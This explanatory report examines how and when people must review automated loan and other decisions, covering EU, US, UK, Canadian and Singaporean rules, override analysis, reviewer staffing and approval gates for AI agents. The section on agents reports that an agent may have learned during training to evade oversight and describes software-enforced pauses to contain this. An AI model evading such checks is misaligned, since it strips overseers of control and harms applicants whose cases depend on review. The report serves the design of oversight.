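Some rules outside the EU determine when a human must act by specifying who makes the decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a person to make the final decision at its higher impact levels. California's SB 1120 allows only a clinician to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Under such a rule, a system's proposed denial has no effect until a clinician adopts it, which amounts to prior approval.

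The Canadian rule bases the need for a human on how serious the impact is, whereas the Californian rule requires a human for denials. Requiring a human for denials protects patients from the error that hurts them most directly and still allows fast approvals. Neither rule guarantees careful review, since a clinician who signs a hundred proposed denials in a row has the same problem as the loan officer with two hundred files.

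The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, California's privacy regulations and Colorado's AI law each have their own rules on automated decisions. California also has a law from September 2026 on dismissals based on AI alone. Complying with Article 22 does not guarantee compliance with any of these, so employers and lenders active in those places need to check the current text of each.

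### The EU timing rules side by side

| Rule | Decision covered | When a person must act | What counts as real involvement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, person involved | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision takes effect | Authority and competence to change the outcome, with a real influence on it | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent exception | The same decisions, made by a machine alone | Afterwards, on request | A person who hears the applicant's view and can change the outcome | 25 May 2018 |
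| GDPR Article 22, exception authorised by law | The same decisions, made by a machine alone | As the authorising law provides | The safeguards in that law | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 14, general rule | Use of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | No fixed moment, but people must be able to intervene while the system is in use | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
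| AI Act Article 14(5) | Action based on a remote biometric match, with exceptions for some public authorities | Before anyone acts on the match | Separate confirmation by two competent people | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 26(10) | Targeted police searches of recorded material for a suspect or convicted person | Police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours | A judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review | 2 December 2027 |

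## What model risk guidance asks of banks

Model risk guidance focuses on the model that scores applicants, unlike the EU rules on automated decisions, which focus on the applicant whom a bank refuses. A bank can follow the guidance in full without anyone rereading a refused applicant's file.

### How a bank manages a model

Even a sound model is risky if a bank uses it for a purpose it wasn't built for, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A score that accurately predicts who will repay a mortgage may be poor at predicting who will overspend on a credit card. If the marketing team uses the mortgage score to set card limits, it is relying on the score for a use its developers never tested.

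A bank keeps an inventory of its models because it can only manage the ones it knows about. It also rates how material each model is, based on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the output matters to business decisions. The imaginary bank would probably rate its mortgage score near the top. It might rate a forecast of Saturday visitors to a branch as immaterial, and then do little more than record that the model exists and watch for new uses that would make it material.

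Developers first state what the model is for, then test whether it does that job. An out-of-sample test uses loans they left out when building the model, for example one in every five. An out-of-time test uses loans from another period, for example 2024 loans for a model built on loans from 2017 to 2022. A model can pass the first test and fail the second if interest rates rose between the two periods.

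Other experts then validate the model. They examine its conceptual soundness (the reasons behind its design, assumptions and data) and compare its output with real results. Validation generally comes before first use. If the bank needs the model urgently, it may use it before validation, and the agencies then consider it sound practice to warn the people concerned about the model's limitations and to consider controls such as limits on its use. Validation before first use resembles prior approval, except that someone approves the model once rather than each refusal.

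Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret. In the SCHUFA case, lenders generally did not know how the scoring company had calculated the score. A lender that followed the US guidance would at least study the score's design, development data and performance, though it might still not know the weight of each factor.

The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about changes. These experts must know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Suppose a validator finds that the model marks down anyone with a gap in employment, because the developers trained it on loans from a recession, when people with gaps had often lost their jobs. She has not effectively challenged the model if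 she can only write a memo that the lending division files away.

Data protection authorities look for much the same qualities in a loan officer as model risk guidance recommends for a validator. However, the officer can grant the current applicant's loan, while the validator's correction helps only later applicants.

Once the model is in use, staff monitor whether it still performs as expected and compare its predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. Suppose the model predicted that 2% of borrowers with scores between 600 and 640 would fall behind in their first year, and 5% did. If that gap exceeds the bank's threshold, the bank may recalibrate the model, rebuild it or apply an overlay, an adjustment to the model's output. For example, it might deduct 15 points from the score of every applicant in a town where the main employer has just closed. Staff use their judgment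 to set an overlay, but it applies to a whole group at once.

Outcomes analysis cannot show how many refused applicants would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them. This gap matters to those applicants, and the agencies do not discuss it. Losses from an overly generous model appear in the accounts within a few years, but an overly strict model only makes the bank earn a little less than it could have, and no report lists the good borrowers it refused. A real bank could only estimate a figure such as 40 good borrowers among 2,000 refusals.

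| Activity | When people act | Who acts | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and rating | Before use, with later updates | Staff who manage model risk | How closely the bank examines the model |
| Development and testing | Before use | Developers, with advice from users | The model's design and data |
| Validation | Generally before first use, then as the bank decides | Experts able to challenge the developers | Whether and how the bank uses the model |
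| Monitoring and outcomes analysis | At intervals during use | Staff who manage model risk, with feedback from users | The model, by recalibration, rebuilding or an overlay |

### What changed in April 2026

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued their first joint guidance on model risk on 4 April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the current guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC publishes with Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC withdrew several other documents on the same day, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance has no separate section on credit scoring.

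The 2011 guidance had no asset threshold (Management Solutions, 2026). The current threshold of $30 billion has an exception for smaller banks that have many complex models or do unusual business. An online lender with $12 billion in assets that scores every applicant with its own model might fall within that exception.

The agencies loosened several other points:

- In 2011 they expected banks to review each model at least once a year. They now leave the timing of validation to depend on the model, how often it changes and the available data. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require annual validation.
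- The 2011 text put more weight on separating validators from the people who build and use a model. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation chart, although effective challenge still requires independence.
- In 2011 they set out duties for the board of directors. The 2026 text does not mention the board.
- They removed the passage on overrides.

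KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* notes that examiners will not criticise a bank solely for departing from the guidance. A bank could therefore skip validating its mortgage score without being criticised for that alone, but an examiner might well call the omission an unsafe practice if the model went on to cause large losses.

The 2026 text covers human judgment mainly as an input to models. Developers use judgment when they choose assumptions, and validators assess and document those choices. Where a design relies heavily on experts, the bank can use outcomes analysis to test their judgment. The agencies write less about the people who use the output. They encourage users to understand a model's limitations, give feedback and supplement the output with "complementary analysis and information", as a loan officer does by reading an applicant's payslips. But the text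 doesn't cover when an officer should depart from the score, who may do so or what the officer should write down.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies devote two sentences to documentation, writing that it supports continuity, helps to track recommendations, responses and exceptions, and helps to repair faulty models. In the earlier version, from 2011, they asked for enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works. Neither version requires a record of each decision, so a bank could document its scoring model perfectly and still be unable to show who looked at a particular refusal.

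### Overrides as evidence about a model

In 2011 the agencies accepted that users of almost any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output. They regarded these overrides as a sign that the model was not performing as intended or had limitations. They expected banks to examine and document the reasons for overrides and to track how the overridden cases turned out. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved on the model's results, the agencies thought the model often needed revision.

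Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing 2,000 loans in a year and officers grant 300 of them anyway, an override rate of 15%. Two years later, 288 of the 300 borrowers (96%) are up to date with their payments, the same rate as among borrowers who scored just above the cut-off. The model therefore probably leaves out something that the officers could see. If only 240 (80%) were up to date, the model would look better than the officers, and the bank might restrict who may override it.

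Overrides also give the bank some of the repayment data that outcomes analysis otherwise lacks, because in this example they are its only loans to people the model would have refused. Officers choose which of these applicants to approve, so the 300 results do not show how the other 1,700 would have repaid.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an override is meant to protect the person concerned. If a loan officer overrides the model and grants a loan because the missed payment on the applicant's record was the bank's own mistake, the override serves that purpose even if no similar case ever comes up and the model needs no revision. For the purposes of the 2011 guidance, that one case would have been weak evidence about the model.

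A bank that holds only one of these views can run into trouble. If managers see overrides as faults, they may press officers to make fewer, and the rate will fall without the model improving. Managers who see overrides as proof of careful review may be pleased with a rate of 15% and never ask why the model gets so many cases wrong.

A bank can avoid both mistakes by letting the officer decide the case freely, having him record a reason, and passing the reasons on to the staff who monitor the model. If 120 of the 300 reasons mention parental leave, the developers can change how the model treats it, so that future applicants who took leave don't depend on an officer noticing the problem. The override rate should then fall because the model has improved. The officer must still be able to override the model, because the revised version will make other mistakes.

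A very low override rate is harder to interpret. If officers override 2 refusals in 2,000, the model may be excellent or the officers may not be reading the files. The 2011 warning was about high rates, which can mean that a model performs badly, whereas automation bias leads to low rates.

Since April 2026, the interagency guidance for US banks has had no passage on overrides. Many banks will probably keep analysing them, because they built the practice into their procedures over fifteen years and counting overrides is a natural part of checking whether a model performs as expected. But if a bank stops, an examiner can no longer cite a sentence in the guidance that recommends the analysis.

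### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

Besides generative AI, the April guidance excludes agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps with little human supervision. Suppose the bank adds a language model that reads payslips and passes the monthly income to the scoring model. If the language model misreads 4,800 as 1,800, the scoring model will correctly calculate a low score from the wrong income. The guidance covers the scoring model, so validators may catch the mistake when they check the quality of its inputs, but the guidance does not cover validating the payslip reader.

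Critics object that banks must now settle the hardest questions alone. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* raises this objection about agentic AI in particular. An OCC report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) adds weight to it. The OCC wrote that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions", and listed a lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the problems. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies' exclusion, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

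Defenders of the exclusion reply that banks still have duties. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes the exclusion to how quickly the technology changes, which would soon make any fixed framework outdated. The agencies write in a footnote to the guidance that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools the guidance does not cover. They can also act against unsafe or unsound practices whatever technology a bank uses. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can apply to AI.

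The defenders are right that the exclusion exempts no one from the general duties. Those duties help when an agent makes large loans that nobody can trace, because such loans could endanger the bank. They do less for people whom an agent wrongly refuses. Losing a few hundred mortgage customers does not threaten a large bank, so an examiner concerned with its safety has little reason to look for wrongful refusals. Refused applicants have to rely on other laws. US lenders, for example, must give them the reasons in an adverse action notice, but can send one without having a person review the case.

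The general duties also depend on examiners' ability to enforce them. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three agencies to rescind policy changes that she says limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Her letter was about cyber threats, but the same examiners would have to judge whether a bank controls its lending agents.

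In April the agencies announced that they would ask banks and the public about model risk and the use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have published this request for information by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether it will cover human review. In late November the FDIC alone published a request about its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's summary of the questions includes ransomware, fixing software vulnerabilities and responding to AI threats, but not who reviews decisions about customers.

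### What the OCC tells its examiners about human review

The OCC has since filled part of the gap on its own. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for its examiners with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions among other uses, and the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to conventional models. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to issue a framework specific to AI.

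Unlike the April guidance, the framework deals directly with people who review individual actions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human in the loop approves actions in advance, while a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A veto period fits the description of a human on the loop if the monitor can stop a refusal before the letter goes out. A bank may choose between the two based on an action's consequences, how reversible it is, how autonomous the system is and how many cases the system handles.

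Under the framework, the reviewer also needs expertise, information, authority and the ability to reject, modify or halt an action, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. Merely clicking a button to approve an action may not count as meaningful oversight. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that high-volume approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene, may undermine oversight. These conditions are similar to what European data protection authorities look for in a reviewer, though the OCC starts from the bank's risks.

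The OCC's illustrative four-tier scale places real-time credit decisions in the highest tier, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the second-highest, "High", according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). A language model that drafts a recommendation for the loan officer would probably be "High", and an agent that refuses applicants within a minute would be "Critical". The OCC attaches no fixed controls to either tier. It classifies systems by their possible consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). It notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

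National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions as one of the framework's considerations for banks. The other National Law Review article on generative and agentic systems advises banks to preserve inputs, approvals, overrides and system changes. These records would give a bank the material for the kind of override analysis that the agencies recommended in 2011.

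The framework is no more binding than the April guidance. It is a tool for examiners, its language is mostly permissive, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it for self-assessment. The OCC has described what a capable reviewer needs when an agent proposes a refusal, but the April guidance does not do so for the conventional score that the bank in the loan case uses. An officer needs information and time in both cases, so a bank would do well to apply the same conditions to its conventional scoring system.

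Examiners began asking about these matters before the framework appeared. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that in June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to describe their human oversight and "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October examiners were also asking whether people remain involved in key decisions and whether banks can track and audit what AI agents decide. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the agencies did not confirm them. They still suggest that a bank should be ready to answer such questions, even if the guidance doesn't cover them.

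Smaller US banks often answer to state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of the country's banks. In September, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank below the $30 billion threshold may therefore face more specific questions about AI from its state examiner than it would expect from the interagency guidance.

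### Britain, Canada and Singapore

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its model risk principles in supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect on 17 May 2024 and apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects these banks to have an inventory of models, independent validation and a senior manager accountable for model risk management as a whole. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it could cover a language model that writes an assessment of an applicant. The US guidance excludes such a model.

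The PRA groups overrides with overlays and other adjustments to a model's output. It expects banks to document and justify these adjustments and to review whether they are still needed. British banks therefore still have supervisory guidance that treats overrides as a response to a model's weaknesses, much as the US agencies did in 2011. The guidance covers the control of model adjustments and does not entitle refused applicants to a reviewer.

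Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, document each one throughout its life, and scale their controls to its risk. The Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision at higher impact levels applies to federal departments but not to banks, so a bank can refuse a loan without a human making the final decision, even where a department would need one for an equally serious decision.

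The draft guidelines on AI risk that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in November 2025 came closest to the EU approach. They apply to financial institutions generally and cover generative AI and AI agents. An institution would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The draft lists human oversight as a separate control, alongside data management, fairness and testing. The authority took comments until 31 January 2026 and proposed a twelve-month transition period, so banks in Singapore may want to check whether a final text has replaced the draft. The draft leaves each institution to decide when a person must look at an individual case, and the British and Canadian texts don't specify this either.

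## Choosing between approval before, a veto period and review after

Where neither the law nor the provider's instructions for use require prior approval, a deployer can choose an arrangement in five steps:

1. Find the moment of commitment by listing every event that lets an outsider act on the result. Suppose the bank's server tells mortgage brokers at five in the afternoon which applications have failed, and sends the letters at six the next morning. The refusal takes effect at five, because a broker may phone the applicant that evening.
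2. Ask what nobody can undo after that moment. If the bank reverses a refused remortgage a week later, the applicant has paid her old interest rate for another week. If she was buying a house, the seller may have found someone else.
3. Estimate how many cases arrive on an ordinary day and on a busy one, and what a delay costs the bank and the applicant.
4. Choose an arrangement for each group of cases. Prior approval suits cases where a mistake does permanent harm and waiting is cheap. A veto period suits cases where the answer must come quickly and errors are rare. Later review suits cases where the organisation can repair nearly all the harm.
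5. Decide what the system does if nobody responds, and build that into the software before the first case arrives.

One system may need different types of oversight for different outcomes. In *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed model for allocating humanitarian aid, the system may put households in a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own, because a mistaken rejection deprives a household of aid, while a mistake in the queue only wastes a trip by the aid agency. The designers adopted this rule on principle rather than deriving it from a test.

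### What it is worth to review before instead of after

Early review has an advantage over later review only if the reviewer notices a mistake that a later correction would not fully repair. Its value per case is:

error rate × catch rate × loss × share that later correction cannot recover − cost of delay

Suppose 4% of the proposed refusals are mistakes, the reviewer notices 50% of them, each mistake costs the applicant 2,000 euros, and 20% of that loss remains even after later correction. Reviewing refusals before they take effect then saves an average of 8 euros a case. If holding a refusal for review costs the bank and the applicant 3 euros between them, early review saves 5 euros a case overall. If it costs them 10 euros, the bank should review afterwards.

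Reviewers' wages cancel out in this calculation because it assumes that the same reviewers read the same cases equally well either way. That assumption fails if the bank reviews a refusal only when the applicant asks. Suppose a quarter of the wrongly refused applicants ask. Later review then recovers 8 euros per refusal on average, while prior approval of every case would save 40 euros, or 32 euros more. Twelve minutes of reading costs 8 euros if a reviewer costs 40 euros an hour, so prior approval is still the better choice unless delay is expensive.

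The bank must also count the applicant's loss. If it counts only the interest it would have earned on the loan, its estimate will be much smaller and it will nearly always prefer review afterwards. For decisions about liberty or medical treatment, a sum in euros is a poor measure of the loss, and the calculation helps mainly by showing which factor matters most.

An average of 8 euros can hide large differences between cases. Suppose 60 of the day's 300 refused applicants are buying a house and would permanently lose 60% of the 2,000 euros, while the other 240 would lose only 10%. Early review is then worth 24 euros for each buyer and 4 euros for everyone else. If delay costs 5 euros a case, the bank should require a person's approval before refusing a buyer and review the other refusals afterwards. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when an environmental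 AI system should pass a case to a person, reaches a general rule by the same logic. With a fixed number of reviews, the cheapest policy uses them on the cases with the largest expected saving, after subtracting the cost of the review and of the reviewer's errors. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before.

### How many reviewers it takes

If the bank proposes 300 refusals a day and an officer needs 12 minutes for each, the reviews take 60 hours, or ten officers working six hours each. At one minute each, they take five hours, and one officer can do them all. The bank could truthfully say in both cases that a person reviews every refusal, but 12 minutes gives an officer time to open the payslips, notice that the applicant's income dipped during parental leave and form his own view. One minute is enough only for simple checks, such as whether the name on the letter matches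 the file.

The shorter review also makes reviewing early less valuable. If the catch rate falls from 50% to 5%, early review is worth 80 cents a case instead of 8 euros, and an overnight delay may well cost more than that. A bank that counts how many files each officer finishes makes this outcome more likely, since overriding the system usually takes longer than agreeing with it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), overriding a system should not harm an officer's career under such a measure.

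Ten reviewers would be too few, because they can finish 50 files an hour and 50 arrive. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for keeping AI agents within set rules, uses a standard formula from queueing theory to calculate the average wait. The formula divides the probability that a new case has to wait by the difference between the number of cases the reviewers can finish in an hour and the number that arrive. With ten reviewers the difference is zero, so the expected wait has no limit. With eleven the average wait is about eight minutes, and with twelve it is under three. The formula assumes that refusals arrive at random during the six hours and that reading times vary widely.

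Suppose the bank can afford only two reviewers. Together they can read 60 files a day at twelve minutes each, which covers the house buyers in the example above. The bank would do better to have them read those files than skim all 300.

### Where prior approval is strongest

Only prior approval guarantees that a person acts before the harm, provided that the person reads the file. This matters most when the result is irreversible. Prior approval also makes understaffing visible, because the queue grows and applicants complain, whereas a veto period hides it.

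The main objection to requiring approval beforehand is that people approve too readily when they must approve everything. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for designing software around AI agents, review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or reviewers are short of time. Baum and Laux add that someone whose approval the process needs is also a participant in it. She becomes familiar with the work but may lose the critical distance that oversight requires. For example, an officer who has released 200 letters by lunchtime may come to see his job as sending letters rather than checking them.

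Prior approval can also do harm by delaying good decisions. If the bank holds loan approvals as well as refusals for human sign-off, a buyer with a strong application may lose the house she wants to buy while she waits for a decision. The bank can avoid this by requiring sign-off only for refusals and releasing approvals at once, if the law lets it automate them.

### Where a veto period is strongest

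A veto period limits the delay, because the applicant gets an answer within, say, 24 hours whether or not an officer opens her file. It also lets reviewers spend more time on some files than others, which matters when errors are rare. If one refusal in a thousand is wrong, officers who spend twelve minutes on every file and notice half of the mistakes work 400 hours for each mistake they catch.

Suppose instead that 12 of the day's 300 refusals are wrong and one officer has six hours to review them. Under prior approval, he has 72 seconds for each file and might catch one mistake. Under a veto period, the system could put at the top of his list 30 refusals whose scores lie near the cut-off or whose documents contradict each other, and he can spend twelve minutes on each. If those 30 include 8 of the 12 mistakes and he notices half, he stops 4 wrong refusals.

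These invented figures show how a prepared overseer could protect people better than a routine approver, as Baum and Laux argue. The advantage depends on how well the system chooses the 30 files for the list. If it chooses no better than chance, they will contain about one mistake, and the officer will do no better than he did under prior approval. A file with a very low score caused by a data error may never reach the list, so the bank should add some randomly chosen files.

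Baum and Laux acknowledge that an overseer has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part in each decision. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", in which she argued that automation often makes the remaining human work harder. An officer who has found nothing to stop for three weeks is likely to read less closely in the fourth. The bank can limit the problem by giving him a set number of files to read each day and by rotating the duty, though this brings back some of the routine that the veto period was meant to avoid.

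### Where later review is strongest

Only review after the decision can use what the applicant knows. Until she receives the decision letter, she has no reason to explain that a missed payment on her record was the bank's mistake, and an officer who reads the file before the decision may have no way to find out. Her explanation may be more useful than another ten minutes spent reading the file.

The reviewer also has more time, because no letter is waiting to be sent, and the bank can choose someone from another department who did not approve the refusal and does not answer to the lending manager. Such a person has less reason to defend the refusal. Under prior approval, the officer who signed the refusal often knows the file best, so a bank may be tempted to send the complaint back to him.

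Review on request misses people who do not ask, and those who wrongly believe they deserved the refusal are unlikely to ask. The bank can reach some of them by also reviewing a random sample of refusals.

Samples can also help to show whether a group of cases needs individual review at all. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends first working out the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. The organisation should then collect about three divided by that rate in clean audits (checks that find no mistake) on the same kind of task. In the loan case, a review costs 8 euros and catches half of the mistakes, each of which costs 2,000 euros. If catching a mistake prevents the whole loss, review pays for itself when more than 0.8% of refusals are wrong. The bank would therefore need about 375 clean audits to justify stopping review. If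 0.8% of refusals were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time.

The auditors must also be able to find the mistakes. If they also miss half of them, the bank needs about 750 clean audits. A single mistake in the sample doesn't prove that review is worthwhile, but the bank then has to draw a larger sample before it can stop reviewing.

*Counting the Bandages* illustrates how stopping checks too early can create more work than it saves. A reviewer who trusted the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. But a wrong figure then reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none otherwise, which added an average of 135 minutes of later work per brief. The reviewer was a language model, and the researchers specified in its prompt how much time checks and errors would take. The result therefore shows how to compare the time saved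 with the later work, but it is little evidence of how loan officers behave.

### Green's case for overseeing the institution

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that any arrangement built around individual reviewers can do what policymakers expect. He compared the assumptions in 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or proposed laws, with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. If this means that the catch rate in the value calculation above is close to zero, it makes no difference whether the bank reviews decisions before or after they take effect.

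Part of his explanation is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. He also argues that the policies contradict themselves by requiring both the consistency of fixed rules and the flexibility of human judgment. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score only if it did not alter their decisions, a condition that Green points out would make the score useless.

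Green's other objection is that a rule requiring a human check lets an agency adopt an unreliable system and then blame the person who did the checking. Detroit's police chief admitted that his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, and the system contributed to a wrongful arrest. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers who followed a false match.

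Green therefore proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency must first write a report justifying its use of the algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. It must then publish the report and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

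His criteria for the first stage help in choosing an arrangement. He asks how much individual discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that decision. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, he would let the algorithm decide most cases under human supervision, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In cases between these, he would keep human decision-makers by default and add the algorithm only where experiments show that it helps them.

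Green's proposal can be combined with any of the arrangements, because he would not abolish individual review, only stop relying on it without evidence. This addresses the objection that institutional approval, like a validator's approval of a model, cannot correct a single case.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that overseers often miss errors or introduce new ones, and they cite Green for the point that some oversight may not be humanly possible. But they treat these failures as a reason to design oversight better. They propose at least three layers: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who look for problems across many cases and change the system, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. Baum and Laux also recommend such layers when the only plausible overseer is someone who already approves the cases. The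 layers would reduce the damage if the loan officer misses something, but they do not refute the evidence Green collected, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

Green's proposal also fits a private bank less well than a government agency, because loan applicants do not elect the credit committee. The bank can still adopt his demand for evidence. Before it chooses prior approval, it should have some reason to believe that its officers catch more mistakes than they add, and the managers who expect the system to save money should not be the only ones to judge this.

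### AI agents that act by themselves

A scoring system produces one output, which a person can review before anyone acts on it. An AI agent may read an application, request a missing payslip, correct the file, calculate the income and send the letter, and each step can have its own consequences. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, including dozens of messages an hour. She gains little from the agent if she approves every reply, but if she only reviews the overall pattern every month, she may discover too late that it has been disclosing unpublished work.

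According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Article 14(4) of the AI Act assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it, which is difficult with agents. Sending every action to a reviewer does not solve the problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says this practice satisfies "the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call for human confirmation before certain irreversible actions, such as emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to a live database. They consider later review insufficient if the provider's risk assessment finds that an action's irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the remaining risk is acceptable, they do not read Article 14 as requiring approval in advance. A refusal letter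 to a house buyer would be a strong candidate for confirmation, but a request for a missing payslip would not.

They would also let the level of oversight vary from case to case. An action based on a credit score close to the cut-off needs closer oversight than one based on a score far from it, because the output is more likely to be wrong. While one action waits for a person, the agent should continue with steps that do not depend on it. For example, it could check the next applicant's documents while an officer considers the first refusal. This removes some of the pressure to approve quickly.

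The software around the agent must enforce the pause. Nannini and colleagues warn that an agent may have learned to evade oversight during training, so instructing it to ask first is not a reliable control. The bank should configure its mail server to reject any refusal letter without an officer's approval attached.

In Besanson's design for purchasing, the software suspends any order of 50,000 euros or more that an agent tries to place and notifies a group of purchasing managers. They have ten minutes to approve, refuse or change the order, and the software checks a changed order again before placing it. If nobody decides in time, the software refuses the order. The organisation sets the amount and the waiting time in consultation with its lawyers. Besanson tested the wider design only in simulations, where it let through no violations of its strict rules as long as the software recognised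 each violation correctly. The simulations cannot show whether managers make good decisions in ten minutes.

A limit on single orders would also miss two orders of 30,000 euros placed an hour apart, so the organisation needs a limit on the total as well. It should also check that ten minutes is long enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, includes the condition that the time allowed must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. If the time is too short, the action should run within limits that people set in advance instead of joining a queue. Any delay before the reviewer starts counts too, so a manager who needs eight minutes to compare the bids and starts three minutes late will miss the ten-minute deadline.

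For everything below the threshold, Baum and colleagues recommend that people set the rules before the agent starts, specifying what it may do, which values it must respect and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, people inspect what it did and revise the rules. A manager delegates to an employee in much the same way, but can ask whether the employee has understood and can rely on his training and experience. The person in charge of an agent has no such assurance, so has to spell out more. The argument is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues recognise that detailed rules may create an illusion of control.

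Such rules can also include conditions that are not tied to a particular action. In *Agent-Native Applications*, the software that coordinates the agents can request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

Whether people can keep up with approval requests depends on how many actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's own products. Most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. These findings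 suggest that people who receive many approval requests soon stop wanting them, and that confirming only irreversible actions would be manageable. But software engineering dominated the sample. An agent that handles loan applications would take a far higher share of consequential actions, because every unsuccessful application ends in a refusal.

### What happens if nobody responds

Every arrangement needs a rule for what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond, because reviewers fall ill, go to lunch and overlook messages. Besanson argues that an action must not go ahead just because nobody was available to consider it, since the human check would then disappear when the workload is highest. In his design, the software refuses the action.

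A bank should be careful when it applies "refuse on timeout" to decisions about people. Refusing a purchase leaves the money in the account, and the buyer can usually try again. If an agent proposes to refuse a loan, the rule blocks the refusal, so the letter isn't sent and the application stays open. A programmer who copies the rule from a purchasing system might instead refuse the applicant because no officer responded in time. The specification should therefore state the result for the person affected, for example "the application stays open and passes to a second officer after two hours".

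A buyer can still lose the house while her case is open, so the bank must set the second officer's deadline well before the seller's. In a routine veto period, the refusal can go out if nobody objects, provided someone was on duty and had time to stop it.

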